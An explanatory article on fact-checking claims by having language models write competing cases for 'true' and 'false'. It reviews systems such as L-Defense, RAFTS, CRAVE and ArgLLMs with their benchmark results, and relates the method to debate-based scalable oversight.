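# Judging a claim by comparing explanations for "true" and "false", and how this relates to AI debate

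## What does it mean to judge a claim by arguing for both answers?

Judging a claim by competing explanations is a method of fact-checking in which a person or program writes the best case that the claim is true and the best case that it is false, then compares the two before deciding. Since about 2024, designers of automated fact-checkers have used this method with language models (programs that produce text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) writing the cases. In AI safety research, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a related method called *debate* in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker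 AI Models Do Not*). The wider aim of this research is *scalable oversight*, meaning methods by which a weaker person or model can reliably check the work of a stronger one.

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides automated fact-checking into three stages. A checker picks out statements worth checking, finds evidence, and then decides whether each statement is true or false, or whether the evidence supports or refutes it. The third stage is called *claim verification*. *Evidence* here means only information that the checker can retrieve from a source its designers trust, such as Wikipedia. In practice, a claim then counts as true if it agrees with that source, which is why the survey often uses "supported" and "refuted" instead of "true" and "false". Each possible verdict is a *label*. There are at least two labels, but many collections of test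 claims add one for "not enough information", and some copy the scales journalists use to grade statements by degrees of truthfulness. The *judge* is the person or model that reads the arguments and gives the verdict.

Researchers often score judges by *macro-F1* instead of plain accuracy. Suppose that 90 of 100 claims are true and that a judge answers "true" every time. Its accuracy is 90%, though it has not caught a single falsehood. Macro-F1 starts from two quantities for each label: precision *P*, the share of the judge's uses of the label that were right, and recall *R*, the share of the claims deserving the label that received it. The F1 score of a label is the harmonic mean of the two,

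$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over the labels. The lazy judge gets about 0.95 for "true" (precision 0.9, recall 1) and 0 for "false", so its macro-F1 is about 0.47. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes the measure as the metric of choice in many tasks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, adopted it for their experiments with AI judges because accuracy would reward a judge that defaults to one verdict.

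### One verdict, one explanation

Most automated checkers use a simpler method than weighing the case for "true" against the case for "false". *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pipeline usually ends with a language model that reads passages and returns a verdict. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a paper from a company that sells an alternative, likewise finds that most checkers return a single model's judgment. Designers who also want an explanation ask for it together with the verdict.

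Guo and colleagues list the qualities that researchers look for in a justification: people should find it readable and plausible, and it should reflect how the model reached its answer. But an explanation can have all of these qualities and still defend the wrong verdict. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT check 200 difficult claims against passages from Wikipedia. It reached the wrong verdict on 22% of them, and it explained those verdicts in the same confident prose as the correct ones.

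That was a 2023 model, but newer models have the same problem. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading laboratories had rates of unsupported statements between 6.5% and 19.2% when summarising a document they were given. They argue that the most dangerous errors are in text that reads well. In their own work, an AI-drafted message credited a lawyer with winning an appeal he had only written about. The sentence read naturally, and nobody checked it before it was sent.

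A reader who gets an explanation for only one answer has little to test it against. She can trust it, or she can check the sources herself, in which case the explanation has saved her no work. She can't tell from the explanation what the opposing case would be, or whether there is one worth making.

### The method in four steps

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Fake News Detection With Large Language Model*, built a fact-checker that supplies the missing case. Without its machinery for sorting evidence and training the judge, the procedure is this:

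1. Gather evidence that bears on the claim.
2. Give a language model the claim, the evidence and the label "true", and have it explain why that label fits.
3. Do the same with the label "false".
4. Compare the two explanations and decide.

In the second and third steps, the model receives a conclusion and has to find the reasoning that would best lead to it, rather than judge the claim itself. Wang and colleagues call this abductive reasoning. One of the two conclusions is normally wrong, so the procedure deliberately produces a bad argument alongside a good one. The researchers assume that the reports on the side of the truth tend to be more informative and sounder, and that the explanation drawn from them will be stronger.

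Si and colleagues tested how well people check facts with such help. One claim from their experiment illustrates the steps. It states that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that Neptune has more than 13 moons. The claim is true. NASA's *Neptune* page names Voyager 2, in 1989, as the only spacecraft to have studied the planet up close, and lists 16 known moons.

First, a search program retrieved ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. The researchers then gave ChatGPT the paragraphs and the claim twice, asking it once to explain why the claim is true and once to explain why it is false. In the supporting explanation, ChatGPT wrote that Voyager 2 flew past Neptune on August 25, 1989, that no other spacecraft has been there, and that the planet has 14 known moons (the count in its evidence). In the refuting explanation, it gave the same spacecraft and date, but added that future missions have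 been proposed, including an orbiter and a flyby, and concluded that more than one spacecraft has visited. It also wrote that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicts the claim of more than 13.

The claim joins two statements with an "and", so refuting it requires disproving only one of them. The refuting explanation includes an argument against each, but both arguments fail, because a proposed mission is not a visit and 14 is more than 13. Read on its own, the explanation is more convincing than this summary suggests. It includes a source, a spacecraft, a date and a number, and the word "contradicting" appears where a reader expects a contradiction. Someone reading quickly through a list of claims could well accept it.

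The supporting explanation makes that much harder. The number 14 now appears in both explanations, so the count is no longer in dispute. Voyager 2's 1989 flyby also appears in both. A second visitor could appear only in the refuting explanation, which offers only proposed missions. The judge now has to decide only whether 14 is more than 13 and what "visited" means, which takes no knowledge of astronomy.

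When Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a single verdict on the same claim, it answered correctly, so the method wasn't needed to get the right answer here. The example shows how the method works, but it is an easy one, because anyone who reads both texts carefully can see the errors.

Comparing explanations doesn't resolve every error. ChatGPT also wrote both cases for a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, which included the statement that his 2,326 wins rank third in major league history. In the supporting explanation he ranks third, and in the refuting one he ranks fifth, which is correct. Comparing the two helps the judge find the disputed number, but the judge still needs the evidence, or some knowledge of baseball, to decide which is right. Comparison is even weaker against a mistake that both sides share. If the Neptune claim had been that the planet has exactly 14 moons,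 two explanations drawn from the same out-of-date passages could easily have agreed on the number, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

### Three procedures that look similar

In the four-step method, the model writes the two cases before it gives any verdict, starting each from its assigned label. Asking a chatbot for a verdict and then for the arguments on each side can produce similar-looking text, but the model writes those arguments with its verdict already in context. Pavlíček and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, report that a model acting as judge drifts towards a score already present in its context, and that telling it to disregard the score does not remove the effect. Objections written under that influence may do little to test the verdict.

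Majority voting is a different way to spend extra effort on a claim. Pavlíček and colleagues asked the same model the same question five times, shuffling the order of the passages each time, and took the most common verdict. This raised the number of correct verdicts from their smallest model from 186 to 196 on 300 claims. But voting takes no account of the reasons behind the verdicts, so it can't correct a model that misreads a passage the same way each time.

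Counting sources has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues describe a false rumour on the Chinese site Weibo about the safety of salt. Three of the reports they collected leaned towards the rumour, but two only remarked briefly on salt and cancer and the third merely repeated it. One report opposed it with detailed evidence that sea salt is not the only kind. A tally would have favoured the rumour three to one. Their program splits the reports into two sides so that the verdict can depend on their quality instead of their number.

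Discussion among several models causes the most confusion, because its inventors also called it debate. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds, until they agree or the majority answer is chosen. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate before a judge, where the participants present arguments and someone else decides. The incentives also differ, because a participant in a discussion is free to change its answer. Pavlíček and colleagues point to experiments in which models gave up correct answers to join an incorrect consensus. The writer of a competing explanation keeps its assigned side, so the judge can see when the case for that side is weak.

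Two questions about the method remain open. The first is whether comparing explanations makes verdicts more accurate. A fair test has to compare the method with a single verdict on the same evidence, and preferably also with a vote, which likewise uses extra computation to improve accuracy. The second is whether the method is a form of debate. If it is, experiments on either would be evidence about both. Si and colleagues compare their paired explanations to a single-turn debate. Wang, Ma and colleagues, who now apply the method separately to each part of a complex claim, refer to "a debate-style reasoning process between competing viewpoints" in *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026). The closest match in the debate literature is what Arnesen, Rein and Michael call double consultancy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play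 Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The judge reads both cases together, but neither arguer has seen the other's. In a debate with replies, the side defending the Neptune claim could have pointed out that 14 is more than 13, but here the judge has to notice it.

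## How does a fact-checking program build and weigh the two explanations?

The four-step method needs a way to find evidence for each explanation and a way to judge which explanation is stronger. Wang and colleagues' 2024 fact-checker, L-Defense, does both with small models trained on claims that journalists had already checked. A large language model only writes the explanations, after the evidence is selected and before the judging. The two sides never reply to each other, though the name suggests two parties defending their answers.

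### Quality instead of quantity

Wang and colleagues designed L-Defense for the period before a professional fact-check appears, when readers can find only unvetted news reports, blog posts and comments. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022) had built an earlier program for the same purpose, described in *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection*. It selected the reports and sentences most useful for a verdict, without separating them into sides. Wang and colleagues objected that such a program tends to favour whatever most reports repeat. To measure this, they calculated what share of all the available sentences closely resembled the ones each program had selected. The average was 32% for the earlier program and 22% for L-Defense, so L-Defense relies less on repetition, although a rarely repeated sentence can also be wrong.

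Wang and colleagues assumed that the explanation for the correct verdict would be better than the explanation for the wrong one. To check this, they had ChatGPT rate pairs of explanations from 1 to 5 for informativeness and soundness. When a claim was true, the explanation for "true" averaged 4.46 for informativeness and 4.45 for soundness, compared with 3.85 and 3.92 for the explanation for "false". The gaps were smaller when a claim was false. The explanation for "false" then averaged 4.06 for informativeness and 4.21 for soundness, compared with 3.95 and 3.88 for the explanation for "true".

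The ratings support the assumption on average, but explanations arguing that a false claim was true were rated almost as informative as those arguing that it was false. ChatGPT both wrote and rated texts in this check, so the scores may partly reflect its own biases. In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues repeated the check with GPT-4 as the rater and explanations from two different models. They found the same tendency, though the size of the gap varied.

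### The claims and the news reports

L-Defense is trained and tested on claims with known answers from two collections that Yang and colleagues assembled, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW. For RAWFC, they took 2,012 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, searched Google for keywords from each claim and kept up to 30 reports per claim. They then removed reports from fact-checking sites and reports published after Snopes had given its verdict. Without that filter, a program could have copied the verdict. Each claim has 21 reports on average.

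Snopes uses many verdicts, which Yang and colleagues merged into three: "true", "false" and "half". LIAR-RAW is larger, with 12,590 claims from the site PolitiFact, but has fewer reports per claim, about 12 on average. Its labels are PolitiFact's six grades, which run from "pants-fire" through "barely-true" and "half-true" to "true". In both collections, about 80% of the claims are for training, 10% for adjusting a program's settings and 10% for the final test. The RAWFC test therefore has only 200 claims, divided almost equally among the three labels.

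Yang and colleagues also marked the sentences in each report that most resembled the fact-checkers' own explanation. L-Defense does not use these marks, because fact-checkers would not yet have explained a new rumour. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) still uses both collections to test defences against contaminated evidence.

### Stage one: ten sentences for each side

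A claim in the RAWFC test comes with about 157 sentences from its reports, too many for a short explanation. L-Defense first gives each sentence two probabilities that add up to 1, $s^{+}$ for how strongly it points to "true" and $s^{-}$ for how strongly it points to "false". A small language model called RoBERTa turns the claim and the sentence into two lists of numbers, and a classifier calculates the scores from these lists, their difference and their product.

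That creates a difficulty with irrelevant sentences. A remark about hand-washing in a report on face masks supports neither answer, but its two scores must still add up to 1, so it might get 0.5 for each. Wang and colleagues correct for this with *attention weights*, which express how much each sentence matters compared with the others. For sentence $j$ and side $v$ (either + or −), the weight is

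$$\alpha_j^{v} = \frac{\exp(a_j^{v})}{\sum_k \exp(a_k^{v})},$$

where $a_j^{v}$ is a relevance score that a further small network calculates from the claim and the sentence. The weights for one side add up to 1 over all the sentences. The final score is the product of the two numbers:

$$\tilde{s}_j^{\,v} = \alpha_j^{v}\, s_j^{v}.$$

Suppose a claim blames a past government for a shortage of masks, and one sentence says the national stockpile ran down years ago. If that sentence has a "true" score of 0.8 and an attention weight of 0.05 (invented numbers, like those below), its final "true" score is 0.04. The hand-washing remark, with a score of 0.5 and a weight of 0.001, gets 0.0005 and ranks far lower. L-Defense ranks all the sentences once by their final "true" score and once by their final "false" score, and keeps the top ten from each ranking. The same sentence can appear in both lists.

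Nobody told the program which sentences support which side. During training it had only the label of the whole claim. Adding up the final scores of all the sentences gives the claim a total for "true" and a total for "false":

$$s_c^{v} = \sum_j \tilde{s}_j^{\,v}.$$

Training pushes the pair of totals ("false" first) towards (1, 0) for a false claim, (0, 1) for a true one and (0.5, 0.5) for a half-true one. It also teaches the program to predict the claim's label directly. The program therefore finds sentences that help predict a label, which may differ from those a person would choose as support. This first stage, used alone as a fact-checker, reached a macro-F1 of 50.7 out of 100 on RAWFC.

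### Stage two: a case for each label

The language model then writes an explanation supporting each label in turn, as in the four-step method, but L-Defense gives it a separate list of ten sentences for each. Si and colleagues had given ChatGPT the same paragraphs for both explanations. With separate lists, the explanations for "true" and "false" can cite different facts and never address the same point.

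Wang and colleagues told the model that the sentences contain noise and allowed it to go beyond them, because they wanted it to add its own knowledge. This makes the explanations richer, but statements in them may have no source in the reports. Each explanation has to be under 200 words and should let a reader judge the claim without any background knowledge.

One of their examples is the false claim that the US Supreme Court had ruled against Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, on impeachment. In its explanation for "true", the model noted that Pelosi had called a newly nominated justice illegitimate, treated this as a sign of disagreement between her and the court, and concluded that the court had ruled against her. In its explanation for "false", the model pointed out that none of the sentences it was given for this explanation mentioned such a ruling. The assumption holds here, because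 the model had no real evidence for "true" and its argument had a visible gap.

When the reports favour only one answer, the program still fills both lists, but the weaker list contains neutral or opposing sentences. Wang and colleagues expect the explanation built from that list to be contradictory or hard to defend.

Another of their examples is the true claim that lions near Kruger National Park in South Africa killed and ate a suspected poacher in February 2018. The explanation for "true" relied partly on a report about a man whom an elephant had surprised while he was hunting illegally. According to the explanation for "false", the sentences it was based on described poaching in the region but no such death. L-Defense correctly answered "true", and Wang and colleagues present the case as support for their assumption. But a careful reader of both explanations could reasonably have preferred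 the one for "false".

### Stage three: the verdict

The judge in L-Defense is a larger version of RoBERTa, but still much smaller than ChatGPT. It takes one continuous text containing the claim, the explanation for "false" and the explanation for "true", and returns a probability for each label. The most probable label becomes the verdict. The judge's input doesn't include the reports or the selected sentences, and it doesn't grade the explanations separately. Wang and colleagues trained it on the labelled claims, so any rule it uses to compare the texts comes from those examples.

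L-Defense compares the two explanations to reach its verdict, but it usually shows the user only the one that supports that verdict.

When the verdict is "half", L-Defense instead displays both explanations, under the headings "What's true" and "What's false". This suits a claim that is partly right and partly wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a claim that Barack Obama's administration was to blame for the shortage of protective masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Snopes had found that the 2009 swine flu outbreak largely depleted the national stockpile and that nobody restocked it, but that the Trump administration had also failed to act. L-Defense's verdict was "half", while ChatGPT, given all the reports at once, and the program by Yang and colleagues both gave "false". But L-Defense's reasoning was only partly right, because its text on what was false cited a lack of evidence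 against Obama and left out his successor's failure to refill the stockpile.

The "half" label is also a problem because Yang and colleagues used it for both "mixture" and "unproven" when they reduced the Snopes verdicts to three. A mixed claim is partly true, but an unproven claim may be entirely true or entirely false. L-Defense treats the two alike, so if it labels an unproven claim "half", the reader gets an explanation of what is true about a statement that nobody has confirmed.

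A tie between the two explanations is ambiguous. It can mean that the claim is half true, or that both explanations are poor. ChatGPT's soundness ratings for half-true claims were almost equal, as one would hope, at 4.10 for the "true" side and 4.09 for the "false" side.

On LIAR-RAW, the judge chooses among six labels, but there are only two explanations. Wang and colleagues show the case for "false" when the verdict is "pants-fire", "false" or "barely-true", the case for "true" when it is "mostly-true" or "true", and both when it is "half-true". A reader who looks up a "barely-true" claim therefore doesn't learn which small part of it was correct.

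### How accurate it was

Wang and colleagues tested two versions, one with explanations from ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model of June 2023) and one with explanations from LLaMA2, a much smaller model that Meta released the same year. On RAWFC, the ChatGPT version reached a macro-F1 of 61.2 and the LLaMA2 version 60.1. The best competing system, FactLLaMA, a language model trained on labelled claims and supplied with search results, scored 55.7. Yang and colleagues' program scored 51.1.

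ChatGPT on its own did worse than any of these, scoring 44.4 when given only the claim and 39.3 when also given all the reports. Wang and colleagues suspect that the mass of reports biased it. This drop is a reason to sort and condense the evidence before judging it.

The gain almost disappeared on LIAR-RAW, where the two versions scored 30.5 and 31.4 and FactLLaMA scored 30.4. The scores are this low partly because there are six labels, and a program gets no credit for answering "mostly-true" when PolitiFact rated the claim "true". Wang and colleagues also measured how far each verdict was from the correct one. L-Defense was off by about 1.3 labels on average, and ChatGPT, given only the claim, was off by 1.4.

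The lead on RAWFC is less impressive than it looks. With 200 test claims, 5.5 points is about eleven claims, and the choice of claims alone could easily move a score near 60 by three or four points. The published scores are also the best of ten runs. When Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025) reran the LLaMA2 version of L-Defense for *Entailed Opinion Matters*, it scored 56 on RAWFC and 29 on LIAR-RAW, about level with FactLLaMA. The two programs also used different evidence, so even a certain lead wouldn't isolate the effect of comparing explanations.

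### Ten annotators and thirty claims

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people judge claims. They recruited ten English-speaking adults to label 30 claims, drawn at random from the RAWFC test, as true, half-true or false. In one condition the volunteers saw only the claim, and in the other they also saw L-Defense's explanations. They made markedly fewer errors with the explanations.

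The volunteers also rated how misleading explanations from several programs were, with lower scores being better. The ChatGPT version of L-Defense scored 1.97, and ChatGPT given all the reports scored 2.22. Explanations that ChatGPT wrote after being told the correct label scored 1.47, which gives an idea of the best achievable result. The volunteers preferred the ChatGPT version of L-Defense to the LLaMA2 version on all four qualities, but when ChatGPT did the rating, it gave the LLaMA2 version equal or higher marks on three of them.

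In a second test in 2026, Wang and colleagues had five annotators judge 30 RAWFC claims. Explanations from L-Defense again reduced errors, and those from its successor, G-Defense, reduced them slightly more. The annotators agreed poorly on the ratings but much better on how the programs ranked. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings scored 0.36 for how misleading an explanation was and between 0.10 and 0.13 for the other qualities.

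Both tests are small, and they mostly measure whether people accept the program's verdict, which is narrower than whether people can judge a claim by comparing explanations. L-Defense normally shows only the winning explanation, so a volunteer who followed it would have been right about as often as the program was.

### Which parts did the work

Wang and colleagues tested what each stage contributed by removing or replacing one part of the LLaMA2 version at a time and measuring the result on RAWFC.

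| Version of L-Defense | Macro-F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.1 | |
| Language model gets random sentences | 56.4 | −3.8 |
| Language model gets no assigned label | 56.0 | −4.1 |
| Language model gets no evidence | 52.5 | −7.6 |
| Judge reads the selected sentences instead of explanations | 51.8 | −8.3 |
| ChatGPT replaces the trained judge | 29.7 | −30.4 |

Evidence helped, but the selection in stage one accounts for only half of the benefit, since randomly chosen sentences already raised the score from 52.5 to 56.4. The explanations mattered more. Without them, the trained judge had to read two lists of ten raw sentences, and its score fell to 51.8, barely above what stage one achieved alone, so part of what the language model provides is a readable summary.

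The version without an assigned label comes closest to testing the idea of arguing for both answers. The language model still wrote two texts from the two lists of sentences, but nobody told it which answer to defend. The score fell by about four points, or roughly eight claims out of 200, which gives some support for assigning sides. The comparison doesn't show what would happen with a single explanation, because the judge still had two texts to compare.

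Replacing the judge caused by far the largest drop. ChatGPT read the same explanations as the trained classifier and got a macro-F1 of 29.7, while random guessing among three equally common labels would get about 33. ChatGPT's average precision and recall were both near 39, so its answers weren't quite random. Macro-F1 falls well below both averages when a judge handles one label far worse than the others, for instance because it hardly ever uses that label.

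ChatGPT had scored 44.4 from the claim alone, so it seems to have done worse when it also read an explanation for each answer, though the two tests also used different instructions. In this system, the comparison worked only after training on labelled claims. Pasting two opposing explanations into a chatbot and asking which is right failed in 2024.

It is less clear what the judge learned from its 1,612 training claims. It may have learned to recognise weak arguments. It may also have learned how a language model writes when defending a falsehood, or how Snopes distinguishes "half" from "false". None of these variants can show which of these it learned. If the judge relies on one language model's writing patterns, it may need retraining whenever that model changes.

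Training also can't make up for evidence missing from the explanations. One claim was that a Harvard study had proved that Apple slows down old iPhones to sell new ones. Snopes rated it half true, because some software updates do slow down phones with worn batteries, which Apple says prevents sudden shutdowns. Neither explanation mentioned batteries, and L-Defense answered "false". Wang and colleagues attribute most of its errors to this kind of failure in stage one.

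### Tests with later models

Kumar and colleagues found the same weakness in untrained judges. They had five language models sort the evidence about each claim into supporting and refuting sentences, write a justification for each side, and then give a verdict. All five did worse with the two justifications than with the raw sentences. On RAWFC, their scores ranged from 24 to 43 with the justifications and from 40 to 59 without them. Most of the models were small, but the result shows that the 2024 failure wasn't specific to ChatGPT or L-Defense's instructions.

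Training again reversed the result. When Kumar and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on Llama's justifications, it scored 88, while Llama had scored 35 as the judge. The 88 isn't comparable with L-Defense's 61, because Kumar and colleagues used the marked sentences in the collection, which Yang and colleagues had chosen for their similarity to the fact-checkers' explanation. Scores within the experiment are comparable, though. A classifier given only the claim scored 46, compared with 77 when it was also given the refuting justification and 80 when it was given the supporting one instead. A justification for just one side therefore provided most of the improvement, and adding the other raised the score by another 8 to 11 points.

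Wang and colleagues reported a similar gain in 2026. Their program, G-Defense, splits a claim into parts and writes two explanations for each. It scored 65.7, while a version that wrote one explanation for each part, with no assigned label, scored 55.9 in the same test. Both versions used retrieved evidence and a trained judge, so this is better evidence that the second explanation helps than anything in the original experiments. With an untrained GPT-3.5 as the judge, G-Defense's score fell to 47.7, well above the 29.7 from 2024 but 18 points below its score with the trained judge.

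Systems that don't compare two explanations can reach similar scores. In *REFLEX*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA2 to give one verdict with one explanation, using fact-checkers' explanations as examples. Given only the claim and no reports, it scored 60.6 on RAWFC, practically the same as L-Defense. Adjusting the model's internal activity to keep its explanations in line with its verdicts raised the score to 65.0. The researchers also trained Qwen-3-8B, a small model from 2025, to give only a verdict from the claim and its evidence, and it scored 63.2. All these systems, including L-Defense, learned from labelled claims.

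The later experiments leave out the strongest models. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for most of their 2026 work so that any improvement would come from their design and not from a newer model, and Kong and colleagues used only models with seven or eight billion parameters. A leading model of 2026 might compare two explanations well without any training on Snopes verdicts. RAWFC would be a poor test of this, because its claims date from 2022 or earlier and a recent model's training data may well include the Snopes articles that fact-check them. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5's training data included similar claims.

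## How else can two explanations be compared, and does accuracy rise?

L-Defense compares the two explanations with a small classifier trained on claims with known verdicts. Other designers have a language model read both explanations and choose, or score each argument and combine the scores by a fixed rule, or measure each explanation for qualities such as simplicity. Most of them report higher accuracy than earlier fact-checkers. But the second explanation may not be the cause, because a new system usually also differs in other ways that can raise accuracy. It may find better evidence, learn from labelled claims, or call a language model ten times where the systems it is compared with call it once. The most informative test therefore compares a system with a version of itself that has the same evidence but writes only one explanation, or none.

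### Solved examples instead of training

*Retrieval Augmented Fact Verification by Synthesizing Contrastive Arguments* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes RAFTS, a fact-checker whose judge is an ordinary language model with no training in fact-checking. RAFTS searches Wikipedia by keyword, or COVID research papers for medical claims, and keeps 20 documents. A ranking model picks the best five. A language model then uses those five documents to write a supporting argument and a refuting argument, each a few sentences long and written without access to the other. RAFTS instructs the model to say so if the documents contain nothing for one side, whereas L-Defense asks for a defence of the label in every case.

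RAFTS next searches a set of labelled claims for up to ten that resemble the new one, and adds a pair of arguments to each. The final prompt lists these examples with their correct labels, followed by the new claim, its two arguments and a blank label for the language model to fill in. The prompt doesn't include the documents themselves, so the judge's only information about them comes from the two arguments.

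Yue and colleagues tested RAFTS on RAWFC, LIAR (PolitiFact claims with six labels) and ANTiVax (tweets about COVID vaccines). HiSS, the best earlier method in their comparison, has GPT-3.5 check a claim step by step using outside sources.

| F1 score | LIAR | RAWFC | ANTiVax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 27.0 | 48.5 | 80.8 |
| HiSS | 37.5 | 53.9 | 85.3 |
| RAFTS with Mistral 7B | 40.8 | 56.6 | 85.4 |
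| RAFTS with GPT-3.5 | 42.0 | 57.3 | 89.7 |

The result in the second-last row is impressive because Mistral 7B is far smaller than GPT-3.5. However, it beats HiSS on RAWFC by only 2.7 points, or about five claims if the test set has the usual 200.

These scores also aren't comparable with L-Defense's, because they match the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. That is never lower than the average of the separate labels' F1 scores, and is often higher. On LIAR, for example, RAFTS with Mistral had a precision of 61.6 and a recall of 30.5, which gives 40.8 under this formula.

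Even so, RAFTS did much better than the untrained ChatGPT judge that Wang and colleagues tried in L-Defense. That judge's average precision and recall on RAWFC were near 39, so it would score about 39 by the RAFTS formula, against 57.3 for RAFTS with a similar model. The solved examples are a likely reason, since ten labelled claims show the judge how Snopes uses "half", which is part of what L-Defense's classifier had to learn in training. But RAFTS also uses different evidence, and the documents, examples and paired arguments all change between "GPT-3.5 alone" and RAFTS, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the second argument. Measuring that would require comparing RAFTS with a version that has the same documents and examples but one neutral summary in place of the two arguments.

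### Two justifications against one summary

Kumar and colleagues ran such a comparison, though not with RAFTS. In the experiment described earlier, their language models sorted the evidence into two groups and wrote a justification from each, which trained classifiers then read. In a parallel experiment, the same language models wrote a single neutral account of what the evidence showed about the claim, in at most 150 words, and the researchers trained the same classifiers on these accounts.

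Classifiers scored much higher with paired justifications than with neutral summaries. On RAWFC, the RoBERTa classifier scored 49 with Llama's neutral summaries and 88 with Llama's paired justifications. On LIAR-RAW, its score rose from 25 to 52. XLNet, a similar classifier, rose from 62 to 87 on RAWFC.

However, the gain depended on which model wrote the texts. When Gemma, another small language model, wrote them, RoBERTa's score on RAWFC fell from 50 with the summaries to 49 with the justifications, and XLNet's fell from 50 to 46. Writing justifications for both sides didn't help in this case, presumably because Gemma's contained little useful information for the classifier.

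The order reversed when the language models themselves acted as judges, without training. On both collections, all five scored higher with the neutral summary than with the two justifications. On RAWFC, their scores ranged from 38 to 62 with the summary and from 24 to 43 with the justifications.

Kumar and colleagues also removed one side at a time from the trained version. On LIAR-RAW, XLNet scored 24 from the claim alone, 37 with only the refuting justification, 49 with only the supporting one and 54 with both. As on RAWFC, one side supplied most of the improvement and the other added less. Unlike an ordinary fact-checker, which explains whichever verdict it has reached, the one-sided classifiers always read the case for the same side, whether or not that side was right. They could therefore learn to recognise when the case for "true" was poor, which is already half of the comparison.

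These gains may be smaller than they appear, because the instructions for sorting the evidence may have included the correct verdict. The published template has a line headed "Label for Claim", beside the claim and the sentence to sort, but Kumar and colleagues don't mention a label when they describe this step. If the line held the correct verdict, the two piles would contain traces of it that a classifier could learn to detect. The scores are high enough to make this worth checking. A single justification gave 77 or 80 on RAWFC, while the best model that the researchers trained on all the raw evidence reached 66. The low scores of the untrained judges count somewhat against a leak, but a classifier trained on 1,612 examples may pick up traces that a model reading one claim at a time might miss.

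### A first opinion, then a trained judge

*CRAVE* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows a language model's verdict with a trained classifier. It checks claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Such claims often refer to people or things indirectly, for example by mentioning a film's director without a name. A language model turns each indirect reference into a question and answers the questions in order. CRAVE then looks up the page for every person or thing it has identified, and keeps the opening paragraphs and those that best match the claim.

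The language model next explains why the claim is true and, separately, why it is false. Each explanation has to cover direct evidence, logical reasoning, the meaning of the words and patterns in the language. The model then reads both and gives a preliminary verdict. Last comes a RoBERTa classifier, which reads the claim with one explanation at a time and produces a set of probabilities from each: $p_1$ from the explanation that the language model preferred and $p_2$ from the other. The final probabilities are a weighted average,

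$$p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1,$$

with weights that the system learns in training.

Zheng and colleagues used two collections of claims, HOVER and FEVEROUS. They divided HOVER by the number of facts a checker has to link together (two, three or four). The table shows accuracy when the right evidence was supplied from the collections, so differences in searching don't affect the results.

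| Version | HOVER, two | HOVER, three | HOVER, four | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CRAVE | 77.9 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 93.6 |
| Best rival system | 77.2 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 92.0 |
| Classifier reads the evidence, no explanations | 70.4 | 68.1 | 70.3 | 92.6 |
| Language model's preliminary verdict is final | 73.1 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 82.5 |
| Classifier reads only the preferred explanation | 77.6 | 75.2 | 71.9 | 93.7 |

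Explanations improved the classifier's results by one to eight points over raw evidence. The gain was much larger when CRAVE had to find its own evidence. The classifier without explanations then got 46% to 53% right, no better than chance, while the complete system got 66% to 75%. A language model can evidently extract the useful parts of noisy paragraphs, but a single summary might help just as much as two opposing explanations.

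In the version in the last row, the classifier apparently received only the explanation for the answer that the language model had preferred. Its accuracy stayed within one point of the complete system's on every test. A version with the same internal design that received both explanations did slightly worse on three of the four tests. The classifier therefore gained almost nothing from seeing the losing explanation, but the language model had already compared the two to decide which one to pass on. None of the variants has the language model go straight from the evidence to a verdict and explain only that verdict.

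The untrained comparison was again the weak part. Treating the language model's preliminary verdict as final lowered accuracy by 5 to 14 points, leaving it below the accuracy of FOLK, an earlier system in which a language model checks a claim piece by piece, on all four tests.

### Arguments as a scored graph

When a language model reads two texts and names a winner, a user can't see how it weighed them. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, replaced the weighing with arithmetic. They borrowed it from computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a graph: each argument is a point, and links show which arguments support or attack which others. Their systems, called ArgLLMs, work as follows:

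1. A language model writes one short argument that supports the claim and one that attacks it. It may decline if it finds no convincing argument for a side.
2. In separate prompts, the model gives each argument a *base score* between 0 and 1, according to how accurate the argument is and how well it makes its case.
3. The claim gets a base score too, either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence that the claim is true.
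4. A fixed rule raises or lowers the claim's score according to its supporters and attackers. If the result is above 0.5, the verdict is "true".

The rule in the main experiments is called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines all the supporters into one number and all the attackers into another. If the supporters have strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and the attackers $a_1, a_2, \dots$, then

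$$v_s = 1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i), \qquad v_a = 1 - \prod_j (1 - a_j),$$

and a side with no arguments counts as 0. The claim's base score $v_0$ then moves to

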